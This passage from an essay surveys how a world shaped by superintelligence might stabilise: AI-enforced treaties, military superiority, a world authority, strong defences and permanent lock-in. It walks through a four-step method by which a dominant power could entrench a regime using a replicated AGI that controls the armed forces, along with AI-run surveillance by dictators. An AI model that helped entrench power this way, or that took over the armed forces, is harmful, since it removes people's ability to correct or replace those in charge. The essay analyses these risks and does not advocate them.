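| Strong defences held by all | Attacks being harder than defence | Yes, if defence stays ahead of every new weapon |

Nonproliferation is hardest to sustain when technology is changing quickly. Aschenbrenner cites the naval limits that followed the First World War as a case where disarmament during rapid change reduced stability. He uses this to argue against an early treaty, but it also applies to the settlement he proposes if, as he expects, invention speeds up after superintelligence.

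AI might help with enforcement. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that two countries could build all their military and police AI to obey a treaty between them. Neither government could then break the treaty without rebuilding its forces. Each side would have to inspect the other's AI and confirm its goals, which nobody can yet do reliably. The treaty would still need constant enforcement, but machines would do most of it, and a change of president would matter less.

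**Military superiority** lets the winner act without anyone's agreement, but being much stronger than an opponent doesn't guarantee political success. Mateusz gives the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as examples. He also thinks that without complete dominance, the United States would have only a short time to secure its position before China caught up. A winner that relied on superiority would therefore be in another race almost immediately and would have to accept the risks of each new upgrade.

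**A world authority**, which Bostrom called a singleton, would end the contest between states, but a group of its citizens could still build a dangerous AI or try to take over the authority. Baruch proposed a much more limited authority, over a single technology, and the two strongest countries would not accept even that.

**Strong defences** might last with little policing, unlike the other three. In this world, vaccines would arrive within days of a new germ, software would have few weaknesses to attack, and no country could disarm another. The programmer Vitalik Buterin has called for "defensive acceleration", or heavy investment in such technology, and Mazarr's plan for resilience has a similar aim. The winner could help most by sharing its best defences, though it would give up some of its superiority.

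*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* takes a pessimistic view of relying on defence, because some weapons, especially biological ones, look much easier to build than to defend against. It suggests that strong controls on the supply of dangerous materials would help but would need much more government involvement. MacAskill adds that defenders had the advantage in the age of castles and in the trenches of the First World War, but attackers eventually overcame it each time. He thinks advanced technology might make the advantage permanent, for example if distant star systems proved almost impossible to conquer. That would do little to protect people on Earth in the next few decades.

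The best arrangement is probably for inspectors to hold back the most dangerous projects while defences improve. The yearly risk could then fall, and the world would depend less on whoever enforced the rules. This arrangement doesn't obviously require a winner. A winner could impose it faster, but several countries could also build it together if they could avoid a catastrophe in the meantime.

A halt wouldn't end the danger by itself either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists "Not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of the halt it recommends. People would still have to solve alignment during the halt or extend it indefinitely.

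### Stable and terrible

The world could also become stable in a way that almost everyone would regret. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in once people can rule out most of the ways it might have turned out in the long run. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers created an institution run by AGI and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years.

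MacAskill explains how a dominant power might do this with a constitution:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives that AGI control of the police and armed forces, or makes every military robot obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original to check that later versions haven't drifted from their purpose.

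He compares the last step to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what they meant in the American constitution, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it.

Critics usually object that nothing in politics has ever lasted that long. MacAskill replies that regimes have changed for reasons that AI could remove. Rulers die and their successors want different things, but AI systems needn't age and their owners could copy them exactly. New inventions upset the old order, but there may eventually be little left to invent. A dominant power would also have no foreign rivals to interfere with it. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year lasts 50 years on average. If AI reduced that chance to 0.01%, the average would be 10,000 years.

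A regime wouldn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can keep itself in power for ten years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then uses those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come well before anyone had the means to rule forever, perhaps while the government was still presenting its powers as temporary.

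Aschenbrenner similarly fears that a dictator with superintelligence could have millions of robot police, AI systems that check every citizen for dissent, and lie detectors that almost never fail. Past dictatorships all ended, but this one might not, because an obedient robot army would never rebel. Besides worrying that the dictator's values would be worse than his own, he says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants to keep institutions that let people disagree and correct their mistakes.

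This is his best reason for wanting a democracy to win, but it is also a reason to worry about what the democracy would do next. A winner might need some of the same surveillance to find every secret AI project. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, notes that better surveillance could help catch bioterrorists and people plotting a coup, but could also help a regime entrench itself. An elected government might install the system for good reasons, and a later one could use it against its opponents.

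Lock-in also requires the ability to give an AI exact goals that it never abandons. Developers can't do this today, as the accidents of 2026 showed. But the racing strategy depends on the winner solving most of this problem, and the same solution would help a bad owner stay in power.

One possible safeguard is to make the winner's powers expire. Forethought's *Better Futures* includes "explicitly temporary commitments" among its ways of keeping humanity's options open. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally agreed to decide after 25 years whether to continue it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. But if a ban on superintelligence expired while the technology was still dangerous, the race could start again. The winner might also refuse to give up its powers, so other countries would need some way to force it to.

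*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks how a national project would end and leaves most of the answers to future research. It asks what the new world order would look like, how the world could make the yearly risk of extinction insignificant, and how to avoid locking in a dictatorship. It also asks how little a winner could interfere in other countries and still keep the world stable. It suggests that a project might aim for one specific strategic capability instead of general superintelligence, because a less intelligent AI would be easier to control. But that AI would also be less help with the problems that followed victory.

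The agenda notes that a successful project could defer to its superintelligent AI on how much to interfere. This would make sense if the AI gave honest advice and its owner was prepared to follow it, even if the advice was to give up power.
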